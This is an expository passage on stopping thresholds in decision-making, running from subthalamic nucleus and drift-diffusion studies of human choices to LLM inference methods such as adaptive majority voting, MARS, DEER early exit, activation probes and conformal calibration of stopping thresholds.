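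The electrical recordings complicate the hypothesis further. Stronger low-frequency activity in the nucleus (2 to 8 cycles per second) predicted a lower threshold on that trial in the first task but a higher one in the second. Herz and colleagues suggest that the frontal cortex has more influence over the nucleus when people are being cautious. Consistent with this, patients whose frontal and subthalamic rhythms became more closely aligned in the second task raised their thresholds more. Alignment accounted for about 42% of the variation between patients, but this estimate is rough because there were only eleven patients.

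*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews later experiments that found the same pattern. Theta activity in the nucleus accompanied higher thresholds only when people put accuracy ahead of speed. An observer therefore cannot tell from a strong theta signal which way the threshold is moving without also knowing how cautious the person is.

Stimulation at particular moments provides causal evidence about when the threshold changes. *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Herz, Little and colleagues, 2018) describes seven patients who completed a task in which either 8% (hard) or 50% (easy) of the dots moved together. Without stimulation, hard trials took a median of 677 milliseconds longer and had a higher fitted threshold. In one session, a device switched the stimulation on and off according to activity in the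 nucleus, so pulses arrived at different moments on different trials. The threshold no longer rose on hard trials when pulses arrived 400 to 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared, but it still rose when they arrived just before the response.

This suggests that the nucleus helps set the threshold early in a decision and does not have to keep holding the response back until the end. The hard trials had weak evidence rather than two well-supported options, so the experiment concerns difficulty more than conflict. Stimulation did not significantly affect how much patients changed their speed when the researchers told them to be fast or accurate.

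### Other functions of the nucleus

*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* (Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the subthalamic nucleus also controls how the threshold falls during a decision. Thirteen patients and 23 healthy people watched pictures of a mouse facing left or right and predicted which way it would run. In each picture, the mouse had a 70% chance of facing the way it would run. The researchers estimated each person's threshold with the method that Malhotra and colleagues had used for visible evidence.

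People differed greatly. One patient had an almost flat threshold, while another responded after two to four pictures almost regardless of what they showed. Stimulation did not change accuracy, response time or the average slope of the threshold. The slopes were about four times as probable if stimulation had no effect as under the alternative (Bayes factor 4.26). This is moderate evidence, and it concerns how the threshold falls, not whether it rises under conflict.

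The task also lacked the kind of conflict in Frank's hypothesis. The mouse could face left in one picture and right in the next, so the evidence was mixed, but each picture supported only one answer. In the image game, both options could have strong support at the same moment. Leimbach and colleagues note that their task also had no time pressure or reward, and that patients took their normal medication, which may have reduced the effects of stimulation. Their result does not refute the hypothesis, but it suggests that the nucleus may matter mainly for fast decisions with conflict or a high reward.

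Parkinson's disease might itself have changed the patients' decisions, so evidence from healthy animals is useful. Branam, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, recorded 203 neurons in two healthy monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. They found three groups of neurons, which matched the predictions of three earlier theories that Yang (2024) describes in *Unraveling the enigmatic role of the subthalamic nucleus*. In one theory, the nucleus works with the frontal cortex to set the threshold and prevent hasty choices. In another, it calibrates the evidence for the competing options. In the third, it helps make adjustments to the threshold more precise.

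Branam and colleagues then applied small currents at 54 sites while the monkeys decided. In 40 of the 54 sessions, a model that allowed the current to alter the decision process fitted better than one that did not. The current reduced the influence of the evidence in 14 sessions and changed non-decision time in 30. It also changed the threshold in some sessions, raising its maximum height in some and lowering it in others, and the threshold tended to fall faster.

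The three groups of neurons lie close together, so a current probably affects several at once. A change in a patient's behaviour under stimulation may therefore not reflect a change in the threshold. *Distinct involvements of the subthalamic nucleus subpopulations in reward-biased decision-making in monkeys* (Branam, Gold and Ding, 2026), a later study with unequal rewards, again found that the groups related differently to the evidence, the threshold and processes outside the decision. Controlling the threshold is probably only one of the nucleus's functions.

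### Evidence that drifts towards the wrong answer

Raising the threshold under conflict helps only if the additional evidence favours the right answer. *Thinking in Vain* examines reasoning in which it often does not. The study uses a well-known kind of puzzle about base rates, the shares of different groups in a population. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, an earlier paper on the same experiment. When told that a person picked at random from 995 lawyers and 5 engineers is "nerdy", many people answer that the person is more likely to be an engineer, although lawyers outnumber engineers 199 to 1.

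The log odds from the coin example show how this happens. The base rate favours "lawyer" by ln 199, or 5.29. Suppose that "nerdy" fits ten times as large a share of engineers as of lawyers. That favours "engineer" by ln 10, or 2.30, which leaves 2.99, or odds of about 20 to 1 for "lawyer". If a reasoner gives the base rate only a quarter of its proper weight, the total is 1.32 minus 2.30, or −0.98, and the evidence drifts towards the wrong answer, with odds of about 2.7 to 1 for "engineer".

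In the experiment, 151 participants each answered 240 questions of this kind and rated their confidence. The researchers varied the base rates and used language models to measure how strongly each description fitted a stereotype. Beucler and colleagues classified 54% of participants as relying mainly on stereotypes, 17% as relying mainly on base rates and 28% as using both in a more balanced way. They fitted a drift-diffusion model whose drift rate is a weighted sum of the base rate and the stereotype strength, and it reproduced the main patterns in choices, response times and confidence.

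The model in *Thinking in Vain* predicts that gains in accuracy diminish sharply as caution rises. A simplified calculation with the earlier formulas shows why. Suppose the drift rate is always 1, towards the right answer on three-quarters of questions and towards the wrong answer on the rest, with noise of strength 1.

| Threshold, z | Mean decision time | Accuracy when evidence drifts the right way | Accuracy when it drifts the wrong way | Overall accuracy |
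|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% | 27% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% | 12% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 98% | 2% | 74% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 75% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 doubles the decision time and adds less than one percentage point to overall accuracy. No threshold can raise accuracy above 75%, because on the remaining quarter of the questions more evidence makes the wrong answer more certain. An observer who trusted the evidence would be just as confident on those questions as on the others. An earlier version of *Thinking in Vain* reports that strongly biased reasoners do make more high-confidence errors.

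In the earlier case of weak evidence, a low threshold was best because waiting brought little information. Here the evidence may be strong, and the reasoner reaches a wrong answer quickly. According to *Thinking in Vain*, biased people hurry through the questions on which more thought would help most and linger over others on which it does little good. A threshold that rises with conflict may not correct this. If the reasoner hardly registers the base rate, it notices little conflict with the stereotype and has little reason to slow down.

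The prediction about caution comes from the fitted model, but data from other experiments support it. In a combined analysis of 2,428 participants, thinking longer did not help highly biased people correct substantially more errors. People who weigh the evidence better can still gain from a higher threshold.

Deliberation can also reduce some biases. *Understanding mechanisms behind discrimination using diffusion decision modeling* reports two studies in which a total of more than 4,500 participants chose applicants for an imaginary honour society. Participants favoured physically attractive applicants from the start and also treated attractiveness as evidence that an applicant was qualified. Asking them to deliberate more raised their thresholds and reduced discrimination.

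One possible reason is that a higher threshold can overcome a head start for the wrong answer. If the drift rate is 1 towards the right answer but the evidence begins half a unit towards the wrong one, a threshold of 1 gives an error rate of 36%, and a threshold of 2 reduces it to 5%. A higher threshold cannot correct a drift towards the wrong answer. In the same studies, making participants aware of the bias also reduced discrimination, by reducing the bias in the drift rate.

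## Sampling answers until one is far enough ahead

One procedure for language models closely resembles Wald's test. The model answers the same question repeatedly, each time with a fresh reasoning trace, and each final answer counts as one observation. Sampling stops when one answer is far enough ahead of the others. As in the base-rate puzzles, however, a higher threshold cannot correct evidence that drifts towards the wrong answer.

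The procedure grew out of majority voting. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, in which a model answers a question a fixed number of times, often 40 or 64, and returns the most common answer. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues made the number of samples adaptive in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023). After each sample, their method estimates the probability that the most common answer so far is the true majority answer, and stops once that probability passes a set level, such as 95%. This reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average and up to 7.9.

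### Using what earlier questions reveal

Aggarwal's rule starts each question with no expectation about how the votes will divide. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) add one in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*. They assume that a model gives each possible answer to a question at its own fixed rate, and they aim to identify the answer with the highest rate, the model's favourite. Nobody knows beforehand which answer that is, but earlier questions may show the usual pattern of rates, for instance 60% for the favourite, 30% for the next answer and 10% for a third, and this pattern serves as the prior.

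If there are only two possible answers, the rule from the coin example applies, with the favourite's rate in place of the coin's bias. For a 5% error rate, the required lead is four if the favourite's rate is 70% and eight if it is 60%.

With more than two possible answers, the calculation has to include every way of matching the observed answers to the rates. Suppose the rates are 60%, 30% and 10%, and four samples have produced one answer three times and another once. If the leader is the favourite, with the 60% rate, the other answer could be either of the remaining two, so the weight is 0.6³ × (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.0864. If the leader is the 30% answer, the weight is 0.3³ × (0.6 + 0.1), or 0.0189, and if it is the 10% answer, the weight is 0.0009. The leader is therefore the favourite with probability 0.0864/0.1062, or 81%, and a rule with a 95% target would keep sampling. After five identical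 answers in a row, the probability would be 97% and the rule would stop.

The number of matchings grows so fast that the exact calculation becomes impractical when a question attracts many different answers. Huang and colleagues therefore keep only three counts, for the leader, the runner-up and everything else combined. They proved that when the rates are known, this simplification costs nothing in the limit of very strict targets. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest rates and δ is the target error rate, the average number of samples is then roughly

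ln(1/δ) / ((p₁ − p₂) ln(p₁/p₂)).

The denominator is the average growth per sample in the log odds favouring the leading answer. Its lead over the runner-up grows by p₁ − p₂ votes per sample on average, and each vote of lead adds ln(p₁/p₂) to the log odds. When the two rates are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

In a simulation where the favourite had a rate of 50% and the runner-up 20%, the three-count rule needed 18 samples for a 99% target, and Aggarwal's rule needed 44. Huang and colleagues also replayed stored answers from real models. They learned the patterns of rates from 70% of the questions in a dataset and tested the rule on the rest. These are the results for everyday-reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA, again with a 99% target.

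| Model | Average samples, with prior | Average samples, Aggarwal's rule | Favourite identified, with prior | Correct answers, with prior | Correct answers, Aggarwal's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.2 | 8.0 | 99.5% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1 | 7.6 | 99.6% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 9.1 | 12.0 | 98.6% | 89.3% | 90.0% |

The prior reduced the number of samples by 22% to 32% and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. With a 95% target, the rule stopped after a single answer for Qwen and GPT-4o mini, because a single answer from either model matched that model's most common answer more than 95% of the time. The savings depend on having earlier questions of a similar kind. In a new domain, the method falls back on Aggarwal's rule.

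For all three models, the rule identified the favourite almost every time, yet the favourite was wrong on more than 10% of the questions.

### Choosing which model to ask next

When several models are available, a program also has to choose which one to ask. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* analyses this choice for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a proposed solution is right or wrong. Each model has two accuracies, the share of right solutions it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, which together determine how far each verdict moves the running log odds.

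Suppose a strict model accepts 60% of right solutions and rejects 95% of wrong ones. Each acceptance adds ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, units of evidence that the solution is right, while each rejection adds only 0.87 units that it is wrong. On average, a query adds 1.14 units of evidence for the correct verdict when the solution is right and 0.70 when it is wrong. These averages are swapped for a lenient model that accepts 95% of right solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones. The strict model therefore needs fewer queries to confirm that a solution is right, and the lenient model needs fewer to confirm that one is wrong.

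The proposed policy is therefore to query the model that most efficiently confirms right solutions while the total favours "right", and the one that most efficiently confirms wrong solutions while it favours "wrong". Price and waiting time are measured per unit of evidence rather than per query, so a slow or expensive model can still be the best choice if its verdicts are informative enough.

Two models are almost enough because, with a strict error target, most queries come after the total has settled on the correct side, when the program needs only the most efficient model for that side. The average number of queries made while the total is on the wrong side stays below a fixed limit however strict the target is, so their share of the cost shrinks towards zero as the target gets stricter. The policy is not exactly optimal, because near a threshold the best model to ask may be one whose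 verdict would push the total just past it. In specially constructed cases, the best policy uses every available model.

The paper tested the policy with 18 models on μ-MATH, a benchmark of 1,084 university-level mathematics problems, each with a proposed solution to judge. At strict error targets, the two-model policy mostly cost a few percent more than a nearly optimal policy that could use all 18. However, the test was a simulation that drew each verdict at random using the chosen model's average accuracies, as though a model's errors on repeated attempts at the same problem were independent.

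A real model tends to repeat its errors when asked the same question again. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. When the same model voted repeatedly on the same item, the estimated correlation between its errors averaged 0.84, with a median of 1.00. Taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced losses. A program that kept asking one specialist model would therefore reach its threshold with much less evidence than it had counted.

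### Stopping parallel traces before they finish

The methods so far wait for one answer before deciding whether to request another, which can be slow. Many systems instead start hundreds of traces at once and count the votes at the end. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how to stop such a run early. Every 2,048 tokens, the method takes a trial answer from each running trace without disturbing it, and estimates whether later changes could overturn the leading answer.

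A small statistical model predicts how likely each trace is to change its answer. It uses features such as how often the trace has already changed and how long it has kept its current answer, and it learns from 16 traces of the same question that run to the end. Predicting which answer a trace will change to is harder, so for each challenger the method assumes the worst case, in which every trace that leaves another answer joins that challenger. A trace that leaves the leader then reduces the lead by two votes, one that leaves a third answer reduces it by one, and one that leaves the challenger increases it by one.

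Suppose 300 of 512 traces support the leader, 150 support the main challenger and 62 support other answers. The lead is 150 votes. If every trace has a 10% chance of changing, the expected worst-case loss is 60 − 15 + 6, or 51 votes, so the run can stop. At 40%, the expected loss is 205 votes, so the run has to continue. A more cautious version of the rule also allows for the loss being larger than expected. The practical version omits that allowance and scales the worst-case losses down according to what happened in the 16 completed traces.

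Chen and colleagues tested three reasoning models on three sets of 30 competition math problems. MARS used 25 to 47% fewer tokens than letting every trace finish, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. They also tested Parallel-Probe, a rival method that stops when the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks and discards traces whose answers keep differing from it. The table gives the results on HMMT, the set where Parallel-Probe lost the most accuracy.

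| Model | Accuracy of the full vote | Accuracy with MARS | Tokens saved by MARS | Accuracy with Parallel-Probe | Tokens saved by Parallel-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 29% | 34.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 62.8% | 25% | 40.4% | 33% |
| Qwen3-next | 86.9% | 86.9% | 31% | 47.9% | 51% |

On one HMMT problem, 89% of the DeepSeek traces at first supported a wrong answer, which kept its lead until about halfway through the run. A rule that waits only for a steady majority would have stopped on that answer. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Parallel-Probe, because Chen and colleagues had to adapt its settings to their longer gap between checks. With the original settings, Parallel-Probe kept its accuracy but saved no more than 4% of the tokens.

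MARS is designed to reproduce the full vote's result. When the full vote is wrong, as it was on more than a third of the HMMT problems for Qwen3-32B, MARS usually gives the same wrong answer sooner.

### A decisive vote for a false answer

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and after 20 samples answer A leads by 14 votes to 6. The odds that A is the answer the model gives more often are (7/3)⁸, or about 880 to 1, because each vote of lead multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. If a misconception leads the model to the wrong answer 70% of the time, the expected vote after 20 samples is 14 to 6 for the wrong answer, and the calculation gives that answer the same odds.

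To turn these into odds that A is true, we also need to know how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose it is right on 80% of questions of this kind, and the rates are still 70% and 30%.

| Lead at which sampling stops | Average number of samples | Chance that the leader is the favourite | Chance that the leader is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 62% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 84.5% | 70.7% |
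| 4 | 9.3 | 96.7% | 78.0% |
| 8 | 19.9 | 99.9% | 79.9% |

Raising the required lead from four to eight more than doubles the number of samples and adds about two percentage points to accuracy, which cannot exceed 80% however large the lead.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. A single sample from the model with the misconception is right 30% of the time, but a majority of 21 samples is right less than 3% of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how common this is on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 answers lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains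 on the other questions were larger. These are small models without reasoning training, and the questions are very hard for them, so voting should lower accuracy on a smaller share of questions for stronger models.

A larger model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. In a smaller test with ten answers to each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same level of agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Some answer keys may be faulty, which would exaggerate these error rates, but 80%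 agreement is still clearly weak evidence on questions this difficult.

### What a different model adds

A different model could help if it made different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. Li and Hai found an average error correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. In their simplest theory, each model's judgement combines a component that all the models share with one of its own, and voting averages away only the second. If every model has accuracy p and the correlation is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of models is

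Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 80% and ρ at 0.6, the result is about 14%. An unlimited committee would therefore remove less than a third of a single model's 20% error rate.

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

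Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' outputs, found about the same correlation within and between companies. The two studies used different tasks and models, so a designer should measure how often two models fail together on the questions that matter instead of relying on which company made them.

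Adjusting the threshold to the stakes helps even when errors are correlated. Li and Hai varied the number of approvals that a committee of models needed before accepting an item. When wrong acceptances carried a larger loss, the best rule required more approvals. Choosing the number according to the losses, while treating the models' errors as independent, reduced average losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the correlations brought the reduction to 16%.

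### What a tool or checker adds

A tool that tests the answer itself can provide evidence that further votes cannot. Suppose a checker passes 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the model's. In the earlier example, voting could not raise the leader's chance of being correct above 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the leader passes the check, the odds rise to 76 to 1, or 98.7%. If the leader fails, its chance of being correct drops to 17%. Running a program or using a formal proof checker can come close to this independence. Asking the same model to review its own answer may not, since the misconception that produced the answer may also affect the review.

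With a reliable checker, the right answer needs to appear only once among the samples, rather than more often than any other answer, as voting requires. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing it at least once in ten samples, but voting over many samples would almost certainly pick a wrong answer. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the committee's main difficulty was recognising the right answer.

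### What a split vote should trigger

A vote that stays split suggests that the model gives the top two answers at similar rates. With rates of 55% and 45%, the formula from Huang and colleagues gives about 230 samples for a 99% target, compared with about 14 for 70% and 30%. The extra samples would only identify which answer the model gives slightly more often.

*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies Wald's test to the two most common answers and lets sampling end early on even weak evidence of a tie. In its data from OpenAI's o3-mini, when the most common answer had less than half of the votes, usually neither of the top two was correct. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the rule used 64 to 85% fewer tokens than a fixed vote over 40 answers, depending on the effort setting, without losing accuracy. However, ConSol still returns the leading answer when it stops because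 of an apparent tie. When the stakes are high, a system should treat that outcome as a reason to withhold the answer or look for other evidence.

Taking more votes is a poor response to split answers. Bahuguna tested a rule that sampled eight answers, accepted the most common one if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise voted over 64 answers. Compared with voting over 64 on every question, the rule saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy. Passing the question to a larger model helps only if that model is better at such questions. Ding simulated a system that sent questions with split votes to GPT-4.1, and it did worse than using GPT-4.1 mini throughout, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on those questions.

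If the vote is split, the model should therefore check the answer with a tool or with another model that has tested better on that kind of question, or else abstain. It should check even a near-unanimous answer when an error would be serious, because the samples may share the same misconception.

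## Stopping one chain of reasoning when its answer looks certain

Voting uses many traces per question, but a program can also monitor a single trace, interrupt it now and then for a trial answer, and stop it once that answer looks certain. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) recorded such trial answers while Qwen3-32B solved a problem about two people's ages. Allen's and Darrell's ages are in the ratio 11 to 7 and add up to 162, and the model had to find Allen's age in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the right answer is 109.

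| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The full trace ran to 1,060 tokens, so stopping at 512 would have cut it by about half without changing the answer. But a rule that stopped as soon as two trial answers agreed would have ended the trace at 128 tokens and given the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's present age.

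Such late checking takes up a large share of many traces. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. No stopping rule is likely to save that much without changing answers, because only the finished trace shows which answer was final. The paper's own method saved 26% on average.

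### DEER, step by step

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule called DEER, which works on existing models without further training. It relies on reasoning models' tendency to write "Wait" when they switch from one line of thought to another.

1. Let the model reason until it writes "Wait".
2. Replace "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer, and let the model write a trial answer.
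3. Average the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the trial answer. This average is the confidence.
4. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, close the trace and let the model answer. Otherwise, remove the trial answer and resume the trace from "Wait".

In one example, the model had to express a double infinite sum in terms of two simpler sums, p and q. It answered p − q after 1,037 tokens with DEER and after more than 5,000 without it.

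A threshold of 0.95 would match Wald's threshold for a 5% error rate if the confidence were calibrated, but the procedure doesn't ensure that. Averaging the token probabilities can also hide doubt. Suppose a trial answer has 20 tokens, and the model is certain of 19 but gives the other a probability of 50%. The average is 0.975, so DEER stops, although the model gives that exact answer only a 50% chance. Yang and colleagues noticed this problem in programming tasks, where long stretches of predictable code can hide doubt about the few tokens that matter.

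On four sets of mathematics and science questions, DEER shortened the traces of four DeepSeek models by 31 to 43% on average and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Those averages give a set of 30 problems the same weight as a set of 500, so a few problems can change them noticeably. Shorter traces also don't show whether stopping early really improves accuracy. In the conference version of the paper, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks, and the average reduction in trace length ranged from 19 to 80%.

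As expected, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 made the model noticeably less accurate on the MATH-500 problem set, and it saved only slightly more tokens. Raising the threshold to 1.0 lengthened the traces and also reduced accuracy. Thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results.

The choice of where to pause also mattered. When Yang and colleagues took trial answers at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the saving fell from 43% to 31%. The stretches of reasoning between pauses were about three and a half times as long, so each trial answer came after a more complete line of thought.

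### Why confidence alone fails on Qwen3

DEER works less well on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, because these models often assign high confidence to wrong trial answers. For Qwen3, DEER therefore stops the reasoning only if the model also produces its end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. The version that used only confidence was the least accurate. Stopping whenever the model produced the end marker, regardless of confidence, worked better. Xiang and colleagues explain that models learn in training when to end their reasoning, so producing the marker reflects the model's assessment of its answer. The probability of the answer's tokens is a poorer guide because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong number.

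Even with both conditions, DEER lowered the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points while saving 23 to 30% of the tokens. Xiang and colleagues instead showed the model its own unfinished reasoning in a separate prompt and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, whether it was sufficient. Stopping only at a score of 100 saved 29 to 35% of the tokens and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. When they asked for the score in the middle of the reasoning trace rather than in a separate prompt, the model was less accurate and wrote more.

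Raising the confidence threshold is therefore an unreliable way to correct for overconfidence. It helps only if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, and a wrong answer with full confidence will pass any threshold. Xiang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that overconfidence grows as reasoning gets longer. If so, a fixed threshold is least effective at preventing wrong answers on the traces that take longest to reach it.

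A related fault is that a model can be confident while it is still exploring. Min and colleagues' method therefore waits until a small text-comparison model finds that the latest step repeats the previous one. It then takes trial answers, which must be confident and agree with each other. Removing the repetition check lowered one DeepSeek model's average accuracy from 60.2% to 56.1%, and removing only the confidence requirement lowered it from 60.2% to 53.7%. Confidence is therefore useful, but it works better alongside evidence about the reasoning itself.

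*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that doesn't use trial answers. The rule compares the model's uncertainty over its most recent tokens with its average uncertainty over the whole trace, and stops the reasoning when the ratio is too high. Words such as "wait" and "but" account for much of this uncertainty, so a burst of them ends the trace. The model therefore gets less time to think when it starts to waver, whereas raising the threshold under conflict would give it more. The rule makes sense if wavering means the model's reasoning is going wrong, but it could also cut off a model that has just noticed a mistake.

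Trial answers also use tokens and time. In Min and colleagues' tests, one Llama-based model used more than four times as many tokens with DEER as it did with full reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Xiang and colleagues found that DEER shortened Qwen3's traces on MATH-500 but increased the time per question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, partly because that implementation didn't check any answers until all the traces had finished.

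A fixed token limit needs only one trial answer and is surprisingly hard to improve on. Dong and colleagues compared early-exit rules on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. They required that full reasoning be right and early exit wrong on at most 5% of questions. Four rules that each used a single signal, including confidence, together saved less than a fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. A small classifier that combined eight features of the trace and its trial answers saved 22.7% on average, compared with 20.5% for the fixed limit. The classifier was clearly better on mathematics with Qwen3, but the fixed limit was better on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions.

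### An answer in the model's activations

A program that can read a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes each token) can avoid trial answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. They trained it on traces cut at random points so that it would work at any stage of the reasoning. A probe that learned which tokens in the trace to weight most heavily succeeded, while a simpler one that used a single token's activations did little better than chance.

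With DeepSeek-R1, they stopped each trace when the probe's confidence in one option reached a threshold, and took that option as the answer.

| Questions | Confidence at exit | Share of original performance kept | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (mostly recall of facts) | 95% | 97% | 68% |
| GPQA Diamond (harder science) | 80% | 97% | 50% |

The probe was trained on MMLU questions, but its confidence was also well calibrated on GPQA. The saving on MMLU was large because reasoning contributed little there. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the start of the reasoning to the end.

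Keeping 97% of performance may still be too little for high-stakes questions. If full reasoning is right 90% of the time, keeping 97% of that accuracy lowers it to 87.3% and raises the error rate from 10% to 12.7%. Boppana and colleagues describe a trace in which the model was asked for the output of a print command in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer climbed to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. A 90% threshold would have stopped the model before this correction.

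### Two thresholds and an error limit

A confidence of 0.95 can correspond to different error rates in different models and tasks, so it means little to the person choosing the threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets that person choose an acceptable error rate instead. Its procedure then finds suitable thresholds using questions with known answers that the developers set aside for this purpose.

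The model stops and answers when its confidence reaches the upper threshold, and stops and abstains when its confidence is at or below the lower one. The upper threshold mainly saves tokens on questions the model has solved, and the lower one on questions it seems unlikely to solve. Davidov and colleagues' rule also stops traces that are going badly, but it bases its cutoff on the value of abstaining rather than on an error limit.

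The lower threshold rises during the trace, so the model has to become more confident on schedule:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(w − sB))).

Here w is the number of tokens so far, B is the token budget, and l and u are the threshold's lower and upper limits. The parameter s sets the fraction of the budget at which the threshold is halfway between l and u, and c sets how steeply it rises. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.0005, a trace needs confidence above 11% after 4,000 tokens, 45% after 8,000 and 79% after 12,000.

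The two thresholds therefore move closer together over time. Similarly, the best threshold fell in Malhotra's games with useless cues, but here the model can abstain instead of guessing.

Each threshold has its own measure of error, called a loss. The upper loss is 1 if the trace stops at the upper threshold with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. For a trace that stops at the lower threshold, the lower loss is the share of trial answers, from the stopping point to the end of the budget, that would have been right. The risk for each threshold is its average loss over all questions of the kind the system will receive.

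Suppose the budget allows ten trial answers and the model gives up at the fourth. If the last five would have been right, the lower loss is 5/7, or 0.71. If only the tenth would have been right, the loss is 1/7, or 0.14, even though full reasoning would still have ended with the correct answer. The measure therefore assigns only a small loss to giving up on questions that the model solves late.

### Calibrating the thresholds

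The calibration has six steps.

1. Run the model to its full budget on n held-out questions, and record the trial answer and confidence at the end of each paragraph.
2. For each candidate upper threshold, find where every trace would have stopped, and average the upper loss.
3. Add √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to this average, where δ is the chance of a failed calibration that the operator will accept.
4. Reject every candidate whose corrected risk exceeds the error limit.
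5. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one that wastes the least reasoning after the first correct answer.
6. Fix the upper threshold and repeat the procedure for the shape of the lower one, with its own loss and limit. The measure of waste here is the share of the budget that the model spent on wrong answers before it stopped.

The correction in step 3 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall below the true average. Without the correction, the search would tend to select thresholds that did well on the held-out questions by luck.

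This example uses 500 held-out questions, an error limit of 10% and a δ of 5%. The correction is √(ln 20/1000), or 5.5 percentage points. The counts in the table are invented.

| Upper threshold | Traces that reach it | Wrong answers among them | Average upper loss | Corrected risk | Within the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 360 | 41 | 8.2% | 13.7% | No |
| 0.90 | 310 | 26 | 5.2% | 10.7% | No |
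| 0.95 | 270 | 17 | 3.4% | 8.9% | Yes |
| 0.99 | 190 | 6 | 1.2% | 6.7% | Yes |

The procedure would normally choose 0.95, since it stops sooner than 0.99. Without the correction, 0.80 would have passed too.

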